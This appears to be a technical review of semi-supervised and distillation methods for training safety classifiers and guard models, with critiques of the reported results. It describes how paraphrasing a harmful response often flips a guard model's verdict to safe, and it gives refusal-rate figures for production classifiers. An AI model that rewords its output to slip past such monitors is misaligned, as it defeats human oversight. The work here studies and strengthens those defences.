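*Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* (2023) tests whether altered copies of text improve self-training for detecting offensive language. Leite, Scarton and Silva used two labelled training sets, one of 13,240 tweets and one of 2,501 conversations with chatbots. They then had a teacher model label 365,456 unlabelled tweets and kept equal numbers of confident pseudo-labels for each class.

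In plain self-training, the student learned from these tweets unaltered. In the other version, it also learned from an altered copy of each tweet, with the original's pseudo-label. Copying the label relies on the same assumption as a consistency loss. Leite and colleagues altered the tweets by back-translating them through German, replacing 30% of the words with synonyms, or swapping 30% of the words with their neighbours.

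The experiment used five pre-trained models on both datasets. Plain self-training beat training on the labels alone in all ten cases, by 0.2 to 1.5 points of macro F1. Adding back-translated copies then lowered the score in eight of the ten cases. The exceptions were RoBERTa-large, the largest model, and DistilBERT, the smallest, both on the chatbot conversations. Synonyms also helped RoBERTa-large on the tweets.

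The paper concludes that augmentation decreases performance in this domain, but its evidence for a decrease is weak. No altered version differed from plain self-training by more than 0.7 points, and the standard deviation over three runs was as high as 0.8. The results for synonyms and word swaps are identical in nine of the ten cases, including the standard deviations, which is unlikely for two different augmentations and may be a reporting error. The back-translation results are better evidence that it failed to help, which is still notable because it worked on reviews.

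To see how often the alterations affected the label, Leite and colleagues ran their first teachers on both versions of the unlabelled tweets. Each method changed the verdict on 23% to 24% of them. Some of the alterations did change the meaning or tone. Back-translation softened a swear word to "hell" in one tweet and replaced "damn" with a much ruder word in another. In other cases the meaning stayed the same and the teacher was inconsistent, which augmentation is supposed to correct. The altered tweets have no human labels, so the two causes can't be separated. Leite and colleagues suggest replacing offensive words only with other offensive words, but acknowledge that this would not cover offensive tweets that contain no such words.

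### Six guard models and their paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied consistency training to three guard models (Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma), using a large and a small version of each. Their scores are probabilities that a response is safe. In one example, a guard model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 but scored a differently worded refusal at 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

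The researchers started with prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, produced the responses and paraphrased them. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that failed. For a set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, the training loss is the average absolute difference from a shared target p̂, known as an L1 loss:

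L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This loss has no labelled part at all. The method relies on what the guard model learned in its original training, and everything depends on where p̂ lies. Pinneri and Louizos tried the mean of the scores, the median, and a "skew-aware" target, which they calculate as follows:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
2. Use the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side.
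3. If the tail is on the safe side, set the target at a low point such as the 25th percentile. If it is on the unsafe side, use a high point such as the 75th. If there is no clear tail, use about the 40th.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The three lowest count as unsafe, but the mean is 0.55, so training towards the mean would lead the classifier to label all five safe. The median is 0.40. The tail is on the safe side, so the skew-aware target is 0.30, and training towards that would lead the classifier to label all five unsafe.

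On BeaverTails, the mean target lowered accuracy by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones, relative to the starting accuracy. The median target lowered it by 0.6% and 1.5%, and the skew-aware target raised it by 2.8% and 2.4%. Pinneri and Louizos found that the mean target pushed scores upwards, so the models changed their verdicts less often partly because they called more text safe.

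The models' scores before training suggest why. Between 59% and 80% of the responses a model scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase it scored as safe, while fewer than 5% of the responses it scored as safe had a paraphrase it scored as unsafe. Averaging scores over a set of paraphrases is therefore more likely to change an unsafe verdict to safe than the reverse. One stray score does not affect the median, but the median also falls on the safe side if most paraphrases of a harmful response score as safe.

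A label flip occurs when at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict from the original response. With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate fell for all six models, and accuracy rose for five:

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
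| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The average gain in accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. The paper's figure of roughly 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy.

The flip rates need more caution. Each is an average over three ranges of the original score, weighted equally regardless of how many responses they contain: unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and safe (from 0.75). For some of the trained models, the published average also differs from the mean of the three ranges' rates. The gap is largest for Llama Guard 8B, where the mean is 27.8%, and Granite Guardian 8B, where it is 5.3%.

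The average flip rate can fall even when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same number, so it can't move a score across the 0.5 threshold. Yet it reduced ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0% by moving responses between score ranges.

Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem. Among responses scored unsafe, the flip rate fell for every model, but only from 59% to 50% for Llama Guard 8B and from 80% to 65% for Granite Guardian 8B. These flips matter most for blocking harm, because the reworded response gets through. Among responses scored safe, the flip rate rose for five of the six models but stayed below 4%.

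Some of the paraphrases may also have taught the models to treat texts with different meanings alike. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. At the similarity level they adopted, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but then it found just 6.5% of the suitable pairs. In one of the paper's examples, Llama Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" as unsafe and its paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", as safe. Training lowered the paraphrase's safety score from 0.90 to 0.44, so the model then classified ordinary security advice as unsafe.

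### Unseen styles and consistent errors

Pinneri and Louizos also tested paraphrases in styles that were absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk, and concluded that the gains generalise. The results support this for responses originally scored as confidently unsafe, where the flip rate fell for all six models, for example from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 8B. For confidently safe responses, the rate fell for three models but rose for Granite Guardian 8B (from 18.9% to 26.9%), Llama Guard 8B (from 6.5% to 10.0%) and Llama Guard 1B (from 13.3% to 17.0%). These three became more likely to flag a safe response when its style was unfamiliar. In the ambiguous range, every trained model still had a flip rate above 55%.

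A more consistent classifier isn't necessarily more accurate, because a consistency loss compares predictions only with one another. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response have safety scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The tail is now on the unsafe side, so the skew-aware target is 0.70. Training towards it removes every flip by making the two correct verdicts wrong. The mean, 0.45, would have been the more cautious target here, even though Pinneri and Louizos call their rule conservative.

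ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest average flip rate after training, at 6.5%, but its accuracy was only 49%. If 55% of the test responses are unsafe, as in BeaverTails as a whole, flagging every response would have been more accurate. Calibration, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, improved for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but worsened for Granite Guardian, where the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.09 for the 2B version and from 0.09 to 0.13 for the 8B version.

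Before training, Llama Guard 8B also gave safety scores of 0.94 and 0.90 to two versions of a claim that women avoid computer science because it is too hard, wrongly classifying a sexist stereotype as safe both times. After training, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40, and both verdicts were correct. Because the two original scores already nearly agreed, the correction probably came from training on other paraphrase sets.

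## Combined methods tested with 200 and 2,000 labels

Self-training depends on pseudo-labels being correct, and consistency regularisation depends on altered copies keeping their labels. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines both methods in one loss. A network labels a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled example, then trains on a heavily altered copy with that label. Two later methods, MarginMatch and MultiMatch, keep this basic loss but select pseudo-labels differently. In December 2025, Dinută and colleagues tested all three on safety data. The methods nearly always helped on new text from the dataset that supplied the labels, but less than half the time on text from other datasets.

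### The FixMatch loss

Three changes turn the consistency loss into the FixMatch loss. Let a(x) be a weakly altered copy of a text and A(x) a strongly altered one.

1. The weak copy's score, f(a(x)), becomes a fixed target for the strong copy.
2. Rounding turns this target into a hard pseudo-label ŷ. Cross-entropy, ℓ(ŷ, f(A(x))), replaces the distance between the two predictions.
3. A confidence threshold τ removes uncertain texts. The confidence c is the larger of f(a(x)) and 1 − f(a(x)), and the indicator 1[c ≥ τ] is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it doesn't.

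With the cross-entropy on the labelled examples added, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(a(xᵢ))) + λ (1/m) Σ 1[cⱼ ≥ τ] ℓ(ŷⱼ, f(A(xⱼ)))

Here n and m are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples in one training batch. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1. For their images, a weak alteration was a flip or a small shift, and a strong one distorted the picture heavily. For text, the weak copy is often the original, and the strong copy is a back-translation or a paraphrase.

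Suppose a batch contains three unlabelled texts:

| Score of weak copy | Pseudo-label | Score of reworded copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Harmful | 0.60 | −log 0.60 = 0.51 |
| 0.93 | None | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.02 | Safe | 0.10 | −log 0.90 = 0.11 |

The text scored 0.97 passes the threshold, so the loss pushes the score of its reworded copy up from 0.60. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the network learns the same mistake on the reworded copy. The text scored 0.93 adds nothing to the loss, although the network classified its two copies oppositely. A squared-difference consistency loss would have penalised that pair by 0.40, the largest penalty of the three. FixMatch ignores some inconsistencies that a consistency loss would correct, so that it trains mostly on labels that are likely to be right.

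The average loss over this batch is 0.21, because FixMatch divides by all three texts, including the one that didn't pass. Early in training, few texts pass, so the unlabelled part of the loss is small. It grows as the network becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why they didn't need to raise λ gradually, as Lee had done, and as Laine and Aila had done.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error of 5.1% with 250 labels. In the same code, Mean Teacher had an error of 32.3% and plain pseudo-labelling 49.8%. FixMatch needed one weakly altered and one strongly altered copy of each image. When Sohn and colleagues used strong alterations for both copies, training broke down early. When they used weak alterations for both, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They also found that a threshold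 well below 0.95 lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, while raising it to 0.99 did little harm.

With very few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which examples are labelled. Sohn and colleagues drew four random sets of ten labelled photographs, one per class, and trained on each set four times. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. Median accuracy was 78% when they used the most typical photograph of each class and 10% when they used outliers. A safety team with few labels can't select examples the same way, because the typicality ranking came from models trained on all the labels. But the results suggest that the team should label ordinary examples of each harm before unusual ones.

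### MarginMatch and past predictions

FixMatch accepts a pseudo-label if the network is confident at that moment. Sosea and Caragea (2023), in *MarginMatch*, also require the network to have favoured the same class earlier in training. They measure this with the pseudo-margin. A network produces one raw output, or logit, for each class before it converts them into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c, the pseudo-margin for that class at training pass t is

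PMᵗ = z_c − max z_i, over all classes i other than c

With only two classes, this is the log-odds of class c. The average pseudo-margin is

APMᵗ = (1/t) (PM¹ + PM² + … + PMᵗ)

Suppose the network gives one prompt harm scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.97 on four successive passes. The margins for "harmful" are −2.20, −0.85, −1.39 and 3.48, averaging −0.24. FixMatch would accept the latest score, but MarginMatch would normally reject it because the average is negative. A prompt with scores of 0.90, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 has an average margin of 2.95 and is much more likely to pass.

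To set the cut-off, Sosea and Caragea assign 5% of the unlabelled examples to an invented extra class. These labels are certain to be wrong, so the margins for the invented class show how wrong labels behave during training. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of those margins. A pseudo-label's average margin must exceed it, and the pseudo-label must also pass a confidence threshold adapted to its class.

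Very old margins say little about the current network, so the method uses a moving average that is meant to favour recent passes. Sosea and Caragea print it as

APMᵗ = (δ/(1 + t)) PMᵗ + (1 − δ/(1 + t)) APMᵗ⁻¹, with δ = 0.997

This formula doesn't match their description. They write that a margin from 200 passes ago is scaled down by 0.55, but the printed formula gives every pass almost the same weight, as a plain average does. An ordinary moving average, 0.003 PMᵗ + 0.997 APMᵗ⁻¹, would give the stated 0.55, since 0.997²⁰⁰ is about 0.55. The code may have used that version, because the moving average and the plain average gave different errors on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class (37.0% and 39.7%). Dinută and colleagues print the same formula, so anyone repeating their work would need to check the code.

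In the image experiments, MarginMatch trained on more of the unlabelled data than FixMatch, yet a smaller share of its pseudo-labels were wrong. Its filter can remove examples whose pseudo-labels change during training, but not a prompt that the network has misclassified from the start, because the average margin for the wrong class is then high.

### MultiMatch and its three heads

Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMatch*, give one network three classification heads, small output layers that share everything beneath them. This adds only about 1% to the number of parameters. Each head learns from pseudo-labels supplied by the other two, and the weight of a pseudo-label depends on how confident those two are:

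| One head's prediction | The other head's prediction | Label for the remaining head | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, confident | Harmful, confident | Harmful | 1 |
| Harmful, confident | Harmful, not confident | Harmful | 3 |
| Harmful, confident | Safe, not confident | Harmful | 3 |
| Harmful, confident | Safe, confident | None | 0 |
| Harmful, not confident | Harmful, not confident | None | 0 |

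A head counts as confident if its average pseudo-margin exceeds a cut-off for the predicted class. MultiMatch sets this cut-off at the 5th percentile of the margins for texts on which two heads agree, or at zero if that is higher, rather than inventing a class to set it. Texts on which only one head is confident count three times as much because Sirbu and colleagues consider them difficult but useful.

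At least one of the two heads must also pass a threshold on its current confidence, which adapts to each class c:

τ_c = τ̄ × p̄_c / max p̄

Here τ̄ is a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled text, p̄_c is a running average of the probability it gives class c, and max p̄ is the largest of these class averages. A class that the network rarely predicts gets a lower threshold, so that texts assigned to it can still be used in training.

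With two classes, this rule can stop filtering the rarer class. Suppose average confidence is 0.95 and the average predicted probability of harm is 0.20. The threshold is then 0.95 for safe texts and 0.95 × 0.20/0.80, or about 0.24, for harmful ones. Every text predicted harmful has a probability of harm of at least 0.5, so all of them pass. With average confidence at 0.95, this happens whenever the average predicted probability of harm is below about 34%. The margin cut-off is then the only filter keeping false alarms out of the harmful pseudo-labels.

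Sirbu and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of reviews, news and questions, with two label counts for each. The mean error was 33.2% without unlabelled text, 29.8% with FixMatch, 26.7% with MarginMatch and 26.4% with MultiMatch. The 0.3-point difference between MarginMatch and MultiMatch is smaller than the variation between runs on most tasks. Removing either filter raised MultiMatch's error by more than a point, while removing the triple weight raised it by only 0.3 points. The history of predictions therefore seems to matter more than the exact weights.

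### The experiment on safety data

Dinută and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-base, a pre-trained language model with about 180 million parameters. They chose it after BERT proved too weak and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on toxic online posts, did poorly on other kinds of harm. They used WildGuardMix to train one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Each had 200 or 2,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful, and the rest of the training set was unlabelled. The full response set had 34,038 pairs, less than half the size of the prompt set. Each result is the F1 score on the harmful class, averaged over three random choices of labelled examples.

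One of the two kinds of strong alteration the researchers compared was back-translation through Russian, German, French and Romanian. They found the back-translated text either too close to the original or, especially with Russian, completely changed.

They instead had language models rewrite the text, with instructions to find potentially harmful words or phrases, replace them with others that kept the same malicious intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. A classifier that had learned only to recognise particular words would then have to detect the intent behind them. Unlike Leite and colleagues' word-for-word replacement, this method can also alter harmful text that contains no offensive words.

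A modified Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, both with safety restrictions removed or absent, did the rewriting. Each produced one version of every text, and training used one of the two, chosen at random. The models rewrote safe texts as well, since nobody knows in advance which unlabelled texts are harmful. Instructing a model to preserve malicious intent is risky when the text has none, because the model could turn an innocent question about killing a computer process into a violent one. Dinută and colleagues acknowledge that the small models sometimes struggled to paraphrase, but they do not report how often a rewrite changed the correct label. They also leave out the confidence threshold, the weight λ and the form of weak alteration.

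### Results on prompts

F1 for harmful prompts, with 200 and 2,000 labels, was:

| Method and alteration | WildGuard, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 | OpenAI set, 200 | OpenAI set, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.828 | 0.531 | 0.659 | 0.642 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch, back-translation | 0.746 | 0.846 | 0.544 | 0.628 | 0.546 | 0.749 |
| MarginMatch, back-translation | 0.767 | 0.836 | 0.518 | 0.627 | 0.570 | 0.725 |
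| MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.780 | 0.840 | 0.547 | 0.630 | 0.571 | 0.742 |
| FixMatch, rewriting | 0.783 | 0.854 | 0.544 | 0.595 | 0.670 | 0.776 |
| MarginMatch, rewriting | 0.783 | 0.855 | 0.583 | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.762 |
| MultiMatch, rewriting | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.589 | 0.585 | 0.672 | 0.776 |

Unlabelled text clearly improved F1 on WildGuard's own test set. A classifier trained on all 77,013 labels scored 0.870. With 200 labels, MultiMatch with rewriting raised F1 from 0.748 to 0.795, closing about two-fifths of the gap to that classifier. With 2,000 labels, it raised F1 from 0.828 to 0.856, closing two-thirds of the gap. The choice of method hardly mattered at 2,000 labels, as all three methods scored within 0.002 of one another when used with rewriting.

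The results on the OpenAI moderation set were very different. With 200 labels, five of the six semi-supervised classifiers beat the one trained on labels alone. With 2,000 labels, all six scored below it, by 0.029 to 0.080. Rewriting, which had done best on WildGuard, did worst here. MarginMatch and MultiMatch with rewriting scored slightly lower with 2,000 labels than with 200, while the classifier trained on labels alone gained 0.128. The paper says semi-supervised learning "does not seem to help" on this set with more labels, which understates the loss.

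On Aegis prompts, the results depended heavily on the type of alteration. With 200 labels, back-translation lowered F1 from 0.642 to between 0.546 and 0.571, while rewriting raised it to about 0.67. These runs differed only in the altered copies, so with a poor choice of alteration, adding unlabelled text can lower the classifier's F1. With 2,000 labels, rewriting raised F1 by at most 0.007, and back-translation again did worse than labels alone.

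Dinută and colleagues report that, with 200 labels, their rewriting method improved results by 4% to 5% on all the prompt datasets. The best gains in the table are 4.7 points on WildGuard, 5.8 on the OpenAI set and 3.0 on Aegis, where a point is 0.01 of F1. Their summary is roughly right for the best method, but FixMatch with rewriting gained only 1.3 points on the OpenAI set. The summary also leaves out back-translation, which lowered F1 by 7 to 10 points on Aegis.

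### Results on responses

The response classifiers did worse overall:

| Method and alteration | WildGuard, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 | XSTest, 200 | XSTest, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.586 | 0.689 | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.566 | 0.632 |
| FixMatch, back-translation | 0.610 | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| MarginMatch, back-translation | 0.611 | 0.686 | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.547 | 0.515 |
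| MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.621 |
| FixMatch, rewriting | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.571 | 0.636 |
| MarginMatch, rewriting | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.469 | 0.572 | 0.505 | 0.641 |
| MultiMatch, rewriting | 0.607 | 0.704 | 0.563 | 0.672 | 0.538 | 0.683 |

On WildGuard responses, the gains were at most 2.5 points with 200 labels and 2.0 points with 2,000. The classifier trained on all 34,038 labels scored 0.721. MultiMatch came close to that score with 2,000 labels, but with 200 labels the best method was 11 points short of it.

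The other datasets gave both the largest gains and some large losses. With 200 labels, FixMatch with back-translation gained 7.0 points on XSTest and 7.4 on Aegis, while MarginMatch lost 7.8 and 1.9. With 2,000 labels, only MultiMatch with rewriting beat the labels-only classifier on XSTest. FixMatch with back-translation scored 0.550 there, down from 0.630 with 200 labels. Nothing in the method explains this drop, so chance may account for part of it.

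The ranking of the two alterations also reversed with more labels. Back-translation beat rewriting in all nine comparisons with 200 labels, but rewriting won eight of nine with 2,000. Dinută and colleagues attribute the first result to noisy rewrites, which they think hurt more when labels are few. That is plausible, since responses are longer than prompts and harder for a small model to paraphrase. But noise doesn't explain why rewriting already worked better on prompts with 200 labels, unless prompt rewrites were much cleaner, which the paper did not measure.

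According to the paper, response classification improved on every dataset with 2,000 labels. This is true of the best of the six semi-supervised classifiers on each test, which was MultiMatch with back-translation on WildGuard and MultiMatch with rewriting on XSTest and Aegis. A developer has to choose one method beforehand, and picking the highest of six scores after the test favours semi-supervised learning because some of the six would score higher by luck.

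It is fairer to compare every semi-supervised score with the labels-only score in its column. On WildGuard's own test sets, 22 of 24 semi-supervised scores were higher. On the other datasets, 14 of 24 were higher with 200 labels, but only 6 of 24 with 2,000. So the unlabelled WildGuard text was less useful on other datasets when more labels were available. The reasons may include the small model and the narrow source of the unlabelled text, both of which Dinută and colleagues acknowledge.

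Rewriting looks better by the same test if the method is chosen in advance. MultiMatch with rewriting beat labels alone in ten of the twelve columns, losing on the OpenAI set with 2,000 labels and on Aegis responses with 200. FixMatch with rewriting also beat labels alone in ten columns, including all six with 200 labels. Both methods gained 2.2 points on average with 200 labels, so MultiMatch's extra heads and weights gave it no overall advantage over the simpler FixMatch.

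### More labels or more unlabelled text

In five of the six tests, the supervised classifier trained on 2,000 labels scored higher than every semi-supervised method trained with 200. On WildGuard prompts, it scored 0.828, against 0.795 for the best method with 200 labels. The exception was Aegis responses, where FixMatch with back-translation scored 0.640 with 200 labels and the supervised classifier scored 0.632 with 2,000.

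But more labels are expensive. The trade-press article *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* (PPC Land) describes content reviewers who produce several hundred labels a week. Growing from a first small set to several thousand expert labels takes them several months and costs about ten times as much. Rewriting each of 77,013 prompts twice takes only about 154,000 short outputs from small models. A team with 200 labels could therefore use unlabelled text while it collects more labels, then check whether that text still helps at 2,000. On the OpenAI set, unlabelled text no longer helped at that point.

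Dinută and colleagues also argue that their classifier stops improving at about 2,000 labels, because a trial with 20,000 brought no significant gain. But their own table shows a 4.2-point rise on WildGuard prompts between 2,000 labels and the full set. This is larger than the 2.8 points that MultiMatch added at 2,000 labels, so if the 4.2-point rise is dismissed, MultiMatch's gain should be too.

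The counts of 200 and 2,000 may understate how many labels the experiment needed. The researchers also held back 8,557 labelled prompts and 3,784 labelled response pairs for validation, but they don't explain how they used this data. If they used it to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the 200-label prompt classifiers relied on more than 8,700 labels.

Balancing the labelled examples also takes work that the label count doesn't include. Even if 1% of prompts were harmful, someone would have to read about 10,000 random prompts to find the 100 harmful ones needed for a balanced set of 200. WildGuardMix was also built for training safety classifiers, so harmful prompts make up a far larger share of its unlabelled data than of ordinary traffic.

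Sirbu and colleagues used IMDB film reviews to test what happens when one class is rare in both the labelled and unlabelled data. They had 1,000 labelled reviews of one sentiment and 10 of the other, with ten times as many unlabelled reviews in the same proportion. FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch all had error rates of 49% to 50%, about the same as a classifier that gave every review the same label would have on a balanced test. Adding a classifier trained on rebalanced data reduced the lowest error rate only to 45%. With only 20 labels, 10 for each sentiment, and balanced unlabelled reviews, MultiMatch had an error rate of 6.9%.

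Neither experiment covers the most likely situation for a safety team, which is a balanced labelled set and an unlabelled pool in which harm is rare. The IMDB result suggests that success on a balanced dataset is poor evidence that the methods would work there. They could still work, because balanced labels might prevent some of the damage, and a classifier with a high error rate at one threshold can still rank texts fairly well.

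Dinută and colleagues report averages across three sets of labels but not the spread, so it is hard to judge how much of the safety result is due to chance. In the image experiments by Sohn and colleagues, the error varied by about 3 points between labelled sets with four labels per class, but by only 0.3 with 25. With 100 labels per class, the WildGuard averages may be fairly stable. Scores on other datasets could vary more, as FixMatch's fall on XSTest suggests. Differences of a point or two on those datasets are weak evidence for or against any method, but the consistent losses on the OpenAI set are harder to attribute to chance.

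Two of the three researchers also helped to develop MultiMatch, and the rewriting method is their own, so an independent test would be valuable. They knew of no earlier study of semi-supervised learning for this task, and no replication on safety data seems to have appeared since. The closest work from 2026, *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, classifies social-media posts made during crises and takes its initial pseudo-labels from GPT-4o, a much larger model than the classifiers it trains. One of its methods keeps every pseudo-labelled post and has two classifiers exchange labels during training. In the paper's experiments, this was particularly effective when labels were extremely scarce.

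## Labels from a larger model

In self-training, the teacher learns the safety policy only from the few trusted labels, which limits every pseudo-label it produces. A large language model has read about fraud, violence and hate speech in pre-training, and it can follow a policy written in plain language. Developers can therefore use one as the teacher and train a small classifier to reproduce its verdicts. This is distillation, and for safety classifiers it usually goes as follows:

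1. Write a policy that lists the harm categories and says what each one includes and excludes.
2. Give the large model the policy and each unlabelled text, and record its verdict or score.
3. Compare some of the verdicts with trusted labels, and correct or remove labels that look wrong.
4. Train the small classifier on the labelled corpus and deploy it without the large model.

Step 2 can take several calls per text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a 2026 comparison of written instructions and examples, the small guard model Shieldstral receives the whole policy of the social network Bluesky ten times per post, once for each harm label.

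The teacher normally labels the corpus once and never trains on its own labels, so its errors don't grow from round to round as they can in self-training. But the student learns to reproduce those errors, and labeling a larger corpus with the same teacher doesn't correct them.

A large model can also apply a different standard from the human raters it replaces. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments from news sites. It flagged 65% of the comments that human raters had called toxic and 19% of the others. These rates imply that the raters considered about 8% of the comments toxic and agreed with only about 22% of Haiku's "toxic" labels. A student model trained on those labels would learn a much broader idea of toxicity than the raters had.

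### The distillation loss

The standard loss comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. With n trusted labels and m texts scored by the teacher, it is

L = λ (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (1 − λ) T² (1/m) Σ ℓ(p_T(xⱼ), f_T(xⱼ))

The first part trains the student on the hard trusted labels y. The second trains it on soft targets, the teacher's probabilities p. ℓ is the same cross-entropy as before, and λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the hard labels.

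The temperature T divides the log-odds of both models before the loss compares them. At T = 4, teacher scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.76 and 0.85, so a difference that was almost too small to matter now affects training. A higher temperature also scales the updates from the soft targets by roughly 1/T², and the factor T² restores their size. After training, the student uses T = 1.

A soft score of 0.6 shows that a text is near the teacher's boundary. A hard label of 1 loses this information and can move the student's score away from the teacher's. At T = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's log-odds is the student's score f minus the target. If the student scores the text at 0.8, the soft target gives a slope of +0.2, so training lowers the score towards 0.6. The hard label gives a slope of −0.2, so training raises the score towards 1.

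In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when trained with soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network assigned to each class. Hinton and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the probabilities of the wrong classes. For example, if a large model rates a picture of a car as more likely to be a garbage truck than a carrot, a small model can learn from this that cars look more like garbage trucks. Each digit has nine wrong classes, but a yes-or-no safety label has only one, so its soft version contains less additional information.

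### Training text written to a constitution

Labelling existing outputs does not add examples of rare harms. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write the training texts as well as label them. Their "constitution" is a set of rules that describe permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry but restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

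A model without refusal training wrote queries covering these categories, then harmful and harmless responses to each query. Each text's label therefore comes largely from the instruction used to produce it. The label can be wrong if the model doesn't follow the instruction, so another prompted model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the texts to make them more varied, which also assumes that the changes preserve the label.

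To limit false positives, Sharma and colleagues wrote rules for permitted content and added harmless queries from outside contractors. Their improved classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while an earlier prototype had refused far more.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, which includes a probe on the model it protects. To train a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, they replaced the synthetic pipeline's hard labels with soft labels from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. Soft and hard labels gave similar results. Using more than about a quarter of the data didn't improve the probe.

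Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token so that it can stop a response midway. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would push the score for that opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the log-odds over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to the exponential of that average. The weight therefore falls mostly on the part of an exchange that looks most harmful, and when the exchange is actually harmless, training strongly penalises the false alarm.

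The final system sends exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious to a fine-tuned classifier and combines the two scores. In a month of production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these flags were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate was probably lower. The paper compares this rate with "0.38%" for the earlier classifiers, but that figure was an increase in refusals, not a refusal rate.

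In the new paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate systems without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe greatly reduced the compute needed, but the system that used it did not have the lowest refusal rate. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did. The systems protected different models, so small differences in their refusal rates mean little.

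### Disagreement as a third label

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models trained on 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and many written by language models. Several Qwen models voted on whether each unlabelled example was safe. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set. But these models all belong to one family, so voting may not remove the mistakes they share.

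The Qwen Team then looked for texts on which reasonable policies might differ. It split the data into two halves and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair of models labelled the half it had not trained on, so that it would not repeat wrong labels it might have memorised. The team marked a text as "controversial" if the two models disagreed on it.

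This method selects texts that a calibrated model trained on equal numbers of safe and harmful texts would score near 0.5. Suppose that model scores a text at 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds and lowers the score to 0.43, while doubling the harmful examples doubles the odds and raises it to 0.75. The two resulting models disagree, so the text is labeled controversial. With these ratios, the same happens to every text with an original score between about 0.33 and 0.67, so the new class is a coarse version of the information in a soft label.

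The Qwen Team also found that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, as in this calculation. Their report's description of the procedure calls the model with added safe examples the strict one, but it probably swaps the two names.

A developer can run the finished guard model in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. F1 on prompts for the 4-billion-parameter version was:

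| Test set | No controversial class | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
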